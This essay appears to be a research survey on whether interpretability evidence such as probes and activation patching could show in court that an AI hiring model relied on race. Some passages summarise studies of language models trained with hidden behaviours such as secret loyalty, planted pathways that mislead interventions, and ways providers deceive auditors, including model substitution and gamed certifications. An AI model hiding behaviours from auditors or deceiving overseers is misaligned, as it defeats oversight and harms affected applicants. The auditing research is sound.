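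For race, a résumé with no name on it is at least a rough equivalent of a neutral input. But race is also hard to remove completely. Kim's team found that it could still be read from X-ray activations after a linear removal. Selectivity is harder to judge for race than for grammar, because someone has to decide which other properties the edit should leave alone. If the edit also changes the model's estimate of a candidate's social class, an analyst could call that an unintended side effect, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might reply that class is part of what race means.

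### States the model never normally enters

Editing activations may also produce a combination that no real input would. The model's response can then be a poor guide to how it works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some methods cause this problem. It recommends taking the replacement activations from a prompt with some words changed, so that they come from a real input. The choice of method can also affect which components appear to matter.

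Sometimes an edit obviously damages the model. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers, which is one reason the researchers used midpoints instead. When Hu and colleagues made their edit four times as strong, Qwen2.5-7B could not name a race in 63% of cases.

Edits that leave a model working normally are more dangerous. The screener described earlier deducts two points when *r* and *s* differ, as they do for everyone in group B and no one in group A. If an analyst sets *r* to 0 for all applicants, the half of group A who had a 1 in both units lose two points because their units no longer match. The half of group B who had a 1 in *r* and a 0 in *s* stop losing points. The deduction now falls on half of each group. If the groups are equally qualified, the difference in average scores disappears, but only because the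 edit has made the deduction arbitrary.

Patching would reveal more. If the analyst copies both *r* and *s* from a group A applicant into a group B applicant's run, the score rises by two points every time. The resulting activations are a combination that real applicants produce. As a control, the analyst can copy both from another group B applicant, which shouldn't change the score. The analyst could report both results for each applicant, along with the effect on answers unrelated to race.

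Patching could also tell us more than a probe can about OLMo 2 and dialect. An analyst could find a race representation using requests that state the writer's race, then patch it between requests that differ only in dialect. If the advice changed while the readings of validation probes for grammar and reading level stayed the same, that would be substantial evidence that an estimate of race affected the advice. If the advice didn't change, the model might be responding to the grammar alone, or it might represent race differently when inferring it from dialect, as Gemma seemed to do with names and labels.

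## How far analysts and methods agree

To run the patching test on OLMo 2, an analyst would have to choose a layer, a way of finding the race representation and a measure of how much the advice changed. Another equally competent analyst might choose differently. If one reported that race affected the advice and the other that it didn't, a court or regulator would have no obvious way to decide between them.

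### Explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes analysts or methods disagree because several explanations fit the same network. The earlier screener that deducts two points when *r* and *s* differ has to detect when exactly one of them is 1, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). A network could do this by working out whether at least one unit is 1 and whether both are, then subtracting the second result from the first. It could also detect *r* without *s*, detect *s* without *r*, and add the results. Both computations give every applicant the same score.

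In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then listed its circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted the units as logical steps such as "and" and "or", an average of 536 interpretations per circuit fitted the activations.

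They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might carry it out. An algorithm passed if swapping activations between inputs always had the effect it predicted. They tried two algorithms, and both passed, in 159 different ways altogether. The evidence can't single out one explanation even under this strict causal test, a problem researchers call non-identifiability.

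Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but more than one reading remained. These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to larger models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should have to show why.

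Much of this disagreement would be harmless in a discrimination case. Two analysts who described the XOR screener's steps differently would still agree that it deducts points when *r* and *s* differ, and therefore from group B. The disagreement matters when the verdict depends on the steps. Datta and colleagues define proxy use by an intermediate computation that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential. Anyone can see the intermediate computations in a program's text, but when a network has hundreds of valid readings, one might contain such a computation and another might not.

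### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Analysts can also agree with each other and be wrong together. Suppose the toy screener has another hidden unit, *w*, which is 0 for every applicant:

$$\text{score} = q - 1.5u - 0.5g + 0 \cdot v - 3w$$

All the scores are the same as before. For a group B applicant with *q* = 7, patching *u* from a group A applicant raises the score from 5 to 6.5. If an analyst instead patches along a direction that combines *v* and *w* equally, the applicant's (*v*, *w*) changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), because the group A applicant's values are (0, 0). The variable *v* has no effect on the score, and *w* never varies unless somebody interferes with it. But here the patch has changed *w*, which adds 1.5 points and brings the score to 6.5 again, so the analyst would mistakenly conclude that the screener uses group information stored along this direction.

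Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a similar network and called the effect an interpretability illusion. They then looked for it in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to someone, so that the right ending is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used for race, to find two directions that seemed to carry the order of the names. One was in a layer that contributes little to this task, according to earlier research. The other was in the model's main channel, to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much of the model's lead for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

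| What they patched | In the minor layer | In the main channel |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that, like *v*, can't affect what comes next. Most of the effect in the minor layer depended on this part, and replacing the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the main channel passed both checks.

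In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the inventors of distributed alignment search object that the check also rejects good directions. In the small network that Makelov and colleagues built, even the direction that carries the signal loses 80% of its effect without its disconnected part. They also point out that the suspicious patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, because several components usually share a task.

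The reply weakens the GPT-2 example, but it doesn't make the toy patch along *v* and *w* better evidence of reliance. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, sensibly suggest settling the matter by asking what the analyst is claiming. An analyst who only wants to control a model can use a pathway that is normally inactive, but one who claims that the model relied on race can't, because that claim is about what the model does when nobody is editing it.

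In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and arranged for them to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that controlled whether a model wrote "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted route, because the search finds whichever route is easiest. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about pathways that push individual units outside that range. When each unit in a planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases.

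The race and gender directions that Karvonen and Marks used are less exposed to this problem than Nguyen and Tan's subspace. A normally inactive unit has the same average in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it out. In the extended toy screener, the difference in averages over (*u*, *v*, *w*) is (1, 1, 0). A search that rewards any effect on decisions doesn't exclude such a unit. But Grant and colleagues found that patching along a difference in averages can also push activations outside their natural range, and later layers might react to that.

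### One model, 15,840 analyses

The most direct test of whether analysts would agree is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and circuits are an obvious candidate for that documentation. Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements if they chose different but defensible settings.

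The model was the small version of GPT-2, and the task was again to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score each connection's importance | 7 |
| How to switch a connection off | 7 |
| Which altered prompts supply replacement activations | 4 |
| How to measure a circuit's success | 4 |
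| The threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| The wording of the prompts | 2 |
| The random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ways to switch off a connection don't use altered prompts, so there were 18,480 distinct combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

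The flip rate is the chance that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If *N* analyses produce a statement and *n* of them produce statement *c*, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts report where the toy screener uses the group signal. Six name *u*, three name *u* and *v* together, and one names the direct path from the input. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree and 54 disagree, so the flip rate is 54/90, or 60%. It is a coincidence that 60% of the analysts also gave the most common answer.

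Of Mahale's 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, covering 41.1% of the analyses, was that the model used a distributed circuit mainly in its early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it used a sparse circuit mainly in its late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider file such a statement only if it covers at least 80% of defensible analyses, and preferably 90% or 95%.

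No single choice explained the flips. Using the same measure of success helped most, but lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Using the same random seed made almost no difference. The circuits also had little in common, with the median pair sharing 4% of the connections that either contained. Whether one circuit got a particular prompt right barely predicted whether another would, so they weren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

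Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the analyses did find something real. But 27.1% is an average over very different cases. With the original statements and size held fixed, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% for circuits of up to 2,000 connections, and zero for those with 5,000 or more. The agreement on large circuits means little, because random circuits of that size also all lead to a single statement.

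The study covers one task and one small model from 2019, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second small model. More than half the analyses produced no circuit. Of those that did, about half used the same measure of success, which was twice the intended share. No human analysts took part. The grid gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real experts would probably mostly use a few popular ones and discard results that contradicted other evidence. The 73.2% is best understood as a measure of how much room the method leaves for choice, not as an estimate of how often two experts would disagree.

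### Fragile and sturdier claims

"This is the circuit" is a demanding claim because it requires that these parts produce the behavior, that the others don't, and usually that no different account would fit as well. Méloux's and Mahale's results both count against it. "Removing this direction changes these decisions" is a claim about the result of a procedure, which another analyst can repeat with the same direction and résumés. It would still be true if twenty other directions had the same effect. The ten analysts who disagreed about the toy screener could all confirm that setting *u* to 0 gives interviews to 30 more applicants in group B.

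The sturdier claim is also weaker evidence of reliance, because it describes an edited model. Patching along *v* and *w* changes the toy screener's decisions too, so an analyst who wants to infer reliance from an edit has to rule out that kind of pathway, along with the incomplete and unselective edits described earlier. The inference is stronger if patching the whole layer has a similar effect, and if the edit changes the decisions for the same applicants as changing the name on the résumé does.

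Analysts who agree about an effect may disagree about what to call it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. One neuron makes the translation masculine. In the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The system is assuming that doctors are men if the neuron represents "doctor", but only expressing a gender that the text supplies if it represents "male". A sentence about a female doctor could settle the question, but more examples like those in the training data can't. A direction built from racially coded names raises the same problem. A claimant can avoid the dispute by saying only that "removing this direction changes these decisions", but will eventually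 have to say what the direction represents.

Nobody appears to have tested the sturdier claim for agreement in the way Mahale tested circuits. The hiring studies each come from one team using its own procedure. Repeating a team's exact edit should give nearly the same result, but a second team that built its own direction might get a different one. This is a concern because small changes to the edit had very different effects in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks and by Shan and Mueller. In a proper test, several teams would each build their own edit for the same model and résumés. The test would then compare the lists of applicants whose decisions changed, because average gaps could match even if the teams disagreed about every individual.

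### What an error rate would require

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the analysts were right. To show that, someone has to test them on models where the answer is known. Such tests are also the only way to measure their error rate, which a court may ask about.

Half of the test models should rely on the forbidden factor, and the organizers have to verify that they do, because training a model to have a behavior doesn't guarantee that it will. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors. Only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

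The other half should not rely on the factor, and these models are harder to build well. A model that contains no information about race would be too easy to clear, so the test needs models that represent race without using it, as the toy screener does with *v*, and some that use a legitimate qualification correlated with race. Many counterfactual input tests could confirm that the factor has no appreciable effect on these models' decisions.

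The analysts shouldn't know which models rely on the forbidden factor, or how many do. Several analysts should examine each model independently, so that the test measures agreement as well as accuracy. Before they start, they should write down what result would count as reliance and when they would answer "not established". Otherwise an analyst could keep changing the settings until a result suggested reliance.

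The result would be the share of models relying on the forbidden factor that the analysts catch and the share of clean models that they wrongly accuse. Suppose these are 80% and 10%, and one commercial screener in ten relies on race. Among 1,000 screeners, the analysts would correctly accuse 80 of the 100 that do and wrongly accuse 90 of the 900 that don't, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Showing that false accusations are rare takes many clean models. If the analysts wrongly accused none of 60 clean models, their true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean models, again with no errors.

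The closest thing to such a study is the benchmark in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labeled fields. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields, so the researchers knew which fields mattered. An AI agent received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to work out the rule. The agent's score fell if it missed a field the model used or named one the model ignored.

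For models that gave no explanation of their decisions, the agent scored 61.6% without a tool and 63.2% with a sparse autoencoder. With relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to the output, it scored 78.4%, but only 56.7% when the rule used four fields. Zhong and colleagues found that the less helpful tools mostly reflected which fields were in the input and gave little sign of which ones affected the decision, which is also a weakness of probes.

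Unlike most benchmarks, *Pando* includes cases where the model is known not to rely on a factor, but it still differs greatly from a hiring case. The fields have labels, the rules are simple, and the analysts are AI agents that couldn't choose which inputs to test. An analyst who could change one field at a time might identify many of these rules without looking inside the model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and less tidy behaviors in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator examine every version 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, and none of the tools that used the model's internals did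 as well. Every version had a hidden behavior and the investigator got ten guesses per run, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would make a false accusation.

It does show how much the choice of tool can matter. With conversation alone, the investigator found that the model deferred too much to users in 17 of 64 runs, and that it had a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. When the investigator also had summaries from an automated testing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare concern in 37. Two auditors who differed only in whether they had those summaries would often have reported different problems in the same model.

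Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models trained on documents describing the behavior were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results on planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. A bias that a hiring model absorbed from ordinary training data could be easier or harder to find than a planted one, so an error rate measured on planted biases would be only a rough guide to the rate for naturally acquired ones.

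## Who controls the model and how evidence can be distorted

Most of the tests described so far require access to the model. In a dispute, the party accused of discrimination, or its vendor, usually holds the model, the records of its decisions and much of the expertise. The accuser has to get the evidence from the other side and needs some reason to trust it.

### Arguments against disclosure

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies legal disputes over access to AI and other automated systems. Companies and agencies often deny that the other side needs the evidence. They say that a general description of the method is enough, that the developer's own studies have already validated the system, or that people made the real decisions. For example, the insurer State Farm, accused of scrutinizing Black homeowners' claims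 more closely, argued that employees handled each claim at their own discretion. Companies and agencies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or take too much work.

Together, these arguments can leave a claimant unable to get the evidence without already having it. Suppose a rejected applicant asks for the toy screener's weights. The best reason to grant the request is that *u* takes 1.5 points from group B, but only someone who already has the weights knows that. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

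They list seven things the two sides have unequal access to: the model, its data, internal documents, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure such as testing software. Getting one may not help without the others. When the *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let them search its training data on two virtual machines it had set up. After more than 150 hours of work, the newspapers lost their programs and search results from one of the machines. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machines.

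The same shortages affect the last step of a disparate impact claim, where the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such an alternative almost always exists, but that the people a model is used to judge rarely have the data, money or computing power to find it.

### The TrueAllele cases

Criminal courts have faced this problem with TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a particular person. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them, and the pattern held across different legal standards for scientific evidence.

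In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that the defense already understood TrueAllele's published method and could rely on existing validation studies. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had some involvement in the seventh.

The defense in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a different program based on the same general method. After a court ordered the release of FST's code, an audit found that the program left out some of the DNA data. This choice was undocumented and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code had heard arguments about errors in comparable software. So a claimant can sometimes use evidence from another system to get access, but only if somebody has already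 won access to that other system.

Civil claimants may have better prospects. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) reviews civil disputes over algorithms and concludes that worries about secrecy are overstated. Judges usually order disclosure of relevant algorithms, with protective orders limiting who can see them. Mahon Scoles found only three decisions since a 2015 rule change that refused a request as disproportionate, and one of those requests covered 20 years of documents. Requests more often failed because the lawyers hadn't explained why the material was relevant.

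This is good evidence that trade secrecy alone rarely defeats a well-argued civil request, but a review of court decisions leaves out people who settled or couldn't afford to ask. Mahon Scoles also thinks the harder task comes earlier, when a claimant has to allege enough facts about a system to avoid dismissal. This is much the same circular problem, since the claimant needs those facts before the exchange of evidence begins. Even once it begins, it may be unclear who has to hand over the evidence. In Mobley's case, Workday and its customers each directed the plaintiffs to the other for applicant records.

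### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could apply to these disputes:

1. The judge asks whether the claimant is unable to prove the claim with their present access but could prove it with the other side's. If not, the request fails.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
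3. The holder can offer a substitute that is equally useful to the claimant and doesn't lower the ratio. It can also withhold the evidence and let the court draw an unfavorable conclusion from its absence.

The second step is

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The risk is the holder's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood.

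In their hiring example, the baseline is query access to the system, information on how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of anonymized applications. They expect a request for the weights to fail. As they apply it, the test would let claimants run counterfactual input tests but usually would not give them internal evidence.

A compromise might still give the claimant some access. Suppose query access is worth $60,000 to the claimant and carries a risk of $20,000 for the vendor, a ratio of 3. Access to the weights is worth $150,000 but carries a risk of $100,000, so the ratio is 1.5 and the request fails. Letting the claimant's expert change activations on the vendor's own computers might be worth $120,000 and carry a risk of $30,000. The ratio would then be 4, and the request would pass.

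In practice, nobody would know these amounts, and the two sides would estimate them very differently. The ratio is also flawed in principle, because queries cost little and are fairly safe, which sets a high standard for all other evidence. A judge applying that standard could refuse the only evidence able to answer the employer's defense.

### What each level of access permits

The table shows what an analyst could learn about the toy screener at each level of access.

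| Access | Possible tests | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions | Outcome statistics | Group A gets 70 interviews and group B gets 40. With qualifications on record, the whole gap is at *q* = 7. |
| Queries | Counterfactual input tests | Switching *g* changes 60 of 200 decisions. |
| Reading activations | Probes | Both *u* and *v* track the group. |
| Changing activations | Internal interventions | Setting *u* to 0 gives group B 30 more interviews. Setting *v* to 0 changes nothing. |
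| Weights | All tests of the model, and tracing the calculation | The deductions are 1.5 points through *u* and 0.5 directly. |

Researchers often call query access "black-box" and full access "white-box", but they disagree about what "grey-box" access includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines it as access to logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model. A court order should therefore list the permitted operations instead of using these labels. Most outside evaluators currently get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

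Cen and colleagues point out that one form of access can often replace another. If the records don't include qualifications, queries can still show whether the group signal matters. If the vendor won't release the weights, it can let an analyst read and change activations through an interface, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for protecting trade secrets. Someone trying to prove but-for cause may need only their own application and the ability to rerun it.

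Other missing evidence cannot be replaced. No number of queries could show how much of the toy deduction goes through *u*. The weights could not replace the records either, because they determine the score for any application but do not list who applied.

### Deception, selection and the wrong version

A company that knows which cases an examiner will check can treat them differently from the rest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators would have found fewer scams even though Meta had not filtered them systematically. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 decisions, split equally between two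 groups, two false answers could hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups.

Explanations of a model can also be manipulated. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that biased classifiers could appear unbiased under two popular explanation methods, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Measurements from inside a network can be made misleading too, as *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) showed for image models.

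Selective reporting can mislead even when no one fabricates a result. Suppose a method detects reliance 80% of the time, and a vendor commissions five independent analyses of a screener that does rely on race. There is a 67% chance that at least one analysis will miss it, and the vendor can publish only that one. Claimants can do the same by testing many factors the model does not rely on and reporting only a false positive. Honest analysts can reach different conclusions about the same model, so either side may have many results to choose from.

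Even an honest and complete test can examine the wrong version of a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably between an outside evaluation and its release. A provider may also update a model without notice, or run a cheaper one under the same name, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Query results therefore reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the examiner's queries reach the same model, with the same settings, as real applications do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) omits this condition when it states that query results are guaranteed to reflect that behavior.

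These problems need different remedies. A full list of the analyses each side ran would expose selective reporting, but it wouldn't show that they were all run on last year's model.

### Preserving the model and proving its identity

The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy of every model version that makes decisions. Whoever keeps the copy can compute a hash of the weights and give it to a third party. The hash is a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend preserving the prompt, settings and any documents the system looked up.

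They rank activations as the most perishable evidence, because a computer may overwrite them within a single request. For most purposes, nobody needs to save them, because an analyst with the weights, the exact input and the settings can recompute them, with small numerical differences between machines. The input is easier to lose. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), immigration officials had used a spreadsheet tool to process visa applications and each day deleted everything it generated. The judge commented that this may not be best practice but didn't order a change.

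A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it produced a particular decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a decision and the exact model and settings that produced it. They note that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't define such a link.

Cryptography could supply part of the evidence that the audited model is the one in use. A provider can publish a commitment, which ties it to a specific model without revealing that model, and then use zero-knowledge proofs to prove statements about the model. *FairZK* (2025) uses such proofs to certify a secret model's fairness score. Its design would let a customer later verify that the same model made a given decision, but the researchers built only the certification step. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running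 the audit inside secure hardware, which would let users check that they are interacting with the audited model. Users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

Proving which model was tested doesn't make the test a good one. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues produced a model that passed a certified audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026). They judged six of nine recent certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable. They recommend using test data that is independent of the model and its training data, which rules out public or reused test sets.

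A certificate may also prove something other than reliance on a forbidden factor. *ZK-SR117* (2026) certified the gap in outcomes between groups on 32,768 real mortgage applications, to within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure. Certifying the gap makes it harder to falsify, but no better as evidence of reliance.

Outsiders can sometimes check a model's identity without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how likely the named model would have been to write each response and checks whether too many responses are unlikely. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, which complicates the comparison. The paper tests the method on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. The examiner needs a copy of the named model, so the method wouldn't work for a vendor's secret screener.

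### Tests the examiner chooses

An examiner can make deception harder by not revealing which answers it will inspect. Godinot and colleagues propose a method in which the examiner and the provider agree on a large pool of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The examiner then retrieves the answers to a random selection of cases, using a cryptographic technique that hides the selection from the provider. The selection includes some check cases, for which the examiner already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from submitting them earlier as an ordinary user.

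If the provider falsifies *m* of *n* answers, the chance that at least one of *k* check cases exposes it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognize a check case.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a provider that tries to hide half of a model's unfairness. On criminal risk data, with race as the protected attribute and 50 check cases, secrecy raised that chance from 68% to 90%. On hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was tiny, secrecy raised it only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

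These are calculations, not results from real attempts at deception. The improvement assumes that a provider unable to identify the tested cases would falsify a larger share of its answers to reduce its risk of failing. A provider willing to take that risk would be harder to catch. The pool also has to resemble the applications the model actually handles.

A company can change its model after an audit, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out, so even a successful audit covers only one period. Repeated, unannounced tests would help. A company may also work through a colluding auditor, a threat that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers but most earlier work ignores.

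### Replication and independent errors

A second examiner, whom neither side chose, could catch a dishonest or careless first one. Charnock and colleagues argue that this requires stable access, meaning the holder keeps the same version available after releasing newer ones. The examiner also needs enough time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, whereas an EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

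Replication can't correct an error that both examiners share, such as testing the wrong version. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is more convincing if the methods producing it fail for different reasons. In the earlier example of 1,000 screeners, a method that caught 80% of those relying on race and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest flagged 80 screeners correctly and 90 wrongly. Suppose a second method has the same rates but makes its errors independently. If only screeners flagged by both methods are counted, 64 are flagged correctly and 9 wrongly, so about 88% of the flags are right, up from 47%. However, 36 screeners that rely on race are missed, up from 20. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, combining them leaves all these figures the same as for the first method alone.

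Outcome statistics and counterfactual input tests are fairly independent of each other. A qualification missing from the records can distort the statistics without affecting an input test. If the company supplies a different model for testing, the input test can give the wrong result, but the statistics still reflect the decisions applicants received. Internal interventions are less independent of input tests because both may use the same copy of the model, supplied by the company.

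The examiner can also use the two kinds of evidence to detect a substituted model. Suppose the toy employer hands over a version that scores on *q* alone. Switching *g* doesn't change its decisions, so it passes the input test. But when the examiner runs the 200 original applications through it, 70 members of group B get interviews, and the records show 40. The 30 mismatches prove that this version, as tested, did not make the original decisions. For a model that samples its answers, the examiner would compare rates over many runs instead.

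This check requires records of the original applications and decisions, which the employer usually also holds. But rejected applicants know what they submitted and what answer they got, so enough of them together could compare the employer's records with their own.

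## Whether a court would admit the evidence and what weight it would carry

In an American discrimination case, an expert witness would normally explain these tests to the judge or jury. The judge first has to decide whether the expert may testify. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

The expert has to be qualified, and the party offering the testimony must show that each of these is more likely than not true:

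- (a) The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to decide a disputed fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. The standard was already the law, but as Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight, admitting the testimony and leaving the jury to decide whether it was reliable.

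Courts usually start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) when they judge whether a method is reliable. In that case, the Supreme Court listed five factors: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this inquiry to all expert testimony and added that judges need not use every factor in every case.

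The table applies the factors to evidence that a model relied on race.

| | Outcome statistics | Counterfactual input tests | Probes | Internal interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Decades of use; analysts can add missing controls | Anyone with query access can repeat them | Held-out data test whether race is readable, not whether the model uses it | Repeatable, but rarely tried on models whose reliance is known |
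| Peer review | Extensive | Extensive for the design, recent for language models | Extensive | Growing |
| Error rate | Known for chance, unknown for omitted variables | Known for chance; one automated version caught 34 of 40 planted rules | Known for reading race, unknown for reliance | Unknown for forbidden factors |
| Standards | Well developed | Partial; testers choose their own names and prompts | Partial, such as control tasks | No agreed way to choose the layer, direction or size of edit |
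| General acceptance | Yes | Yes, for the design | Yes, but only to show what the activations contain | As a research tool; disputed as proof of mechanism |

### How each kind of evidence would fare

A court would usually admit outcome statistics, and when judges exclude them, the reason tends to be how the expert did the work. In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education* (2014), the agency claimed that an employer's credit checks screened out Black applicants. The records didn't include race, so the agency's expert had a team judge it from driver's license photographs. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, calling the method "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself". An analyst who guesses race from names to fill gaps in hiring records would face the same questions, but could at least cite published studies of how often such guesses are wrong.

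Counterfactual input tests follow a respected method from housing cases, in which civil rights groups send Black and white testers to ask about the same apartment. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester who had been lied to about vacancies to sue on her own behalf. The obvious challenges to a counterfactual test fall under Rule 702(b) and (d). If the expert tested last year's model, or used a prompt the employer never used, the data may be insufficient under (b). If the expert changed only names, an opinion about race goes further than the test did, which invites a challenge under (d).

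The problem with probes is what *Daubert* calls fit. The Court gave the example of an expert on the phases of the moon, who could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. A probe fits the question of whether a model's activations contain information about race. If a vendor told the jury that its model had no means of distinguishing Black applicants from white ones, a successful probe could properly be used to contradict that claim. But a court should exclude the same probe if it is offered to prove that the model used race in its scoring, unless other evidence links the information about race to the scores.

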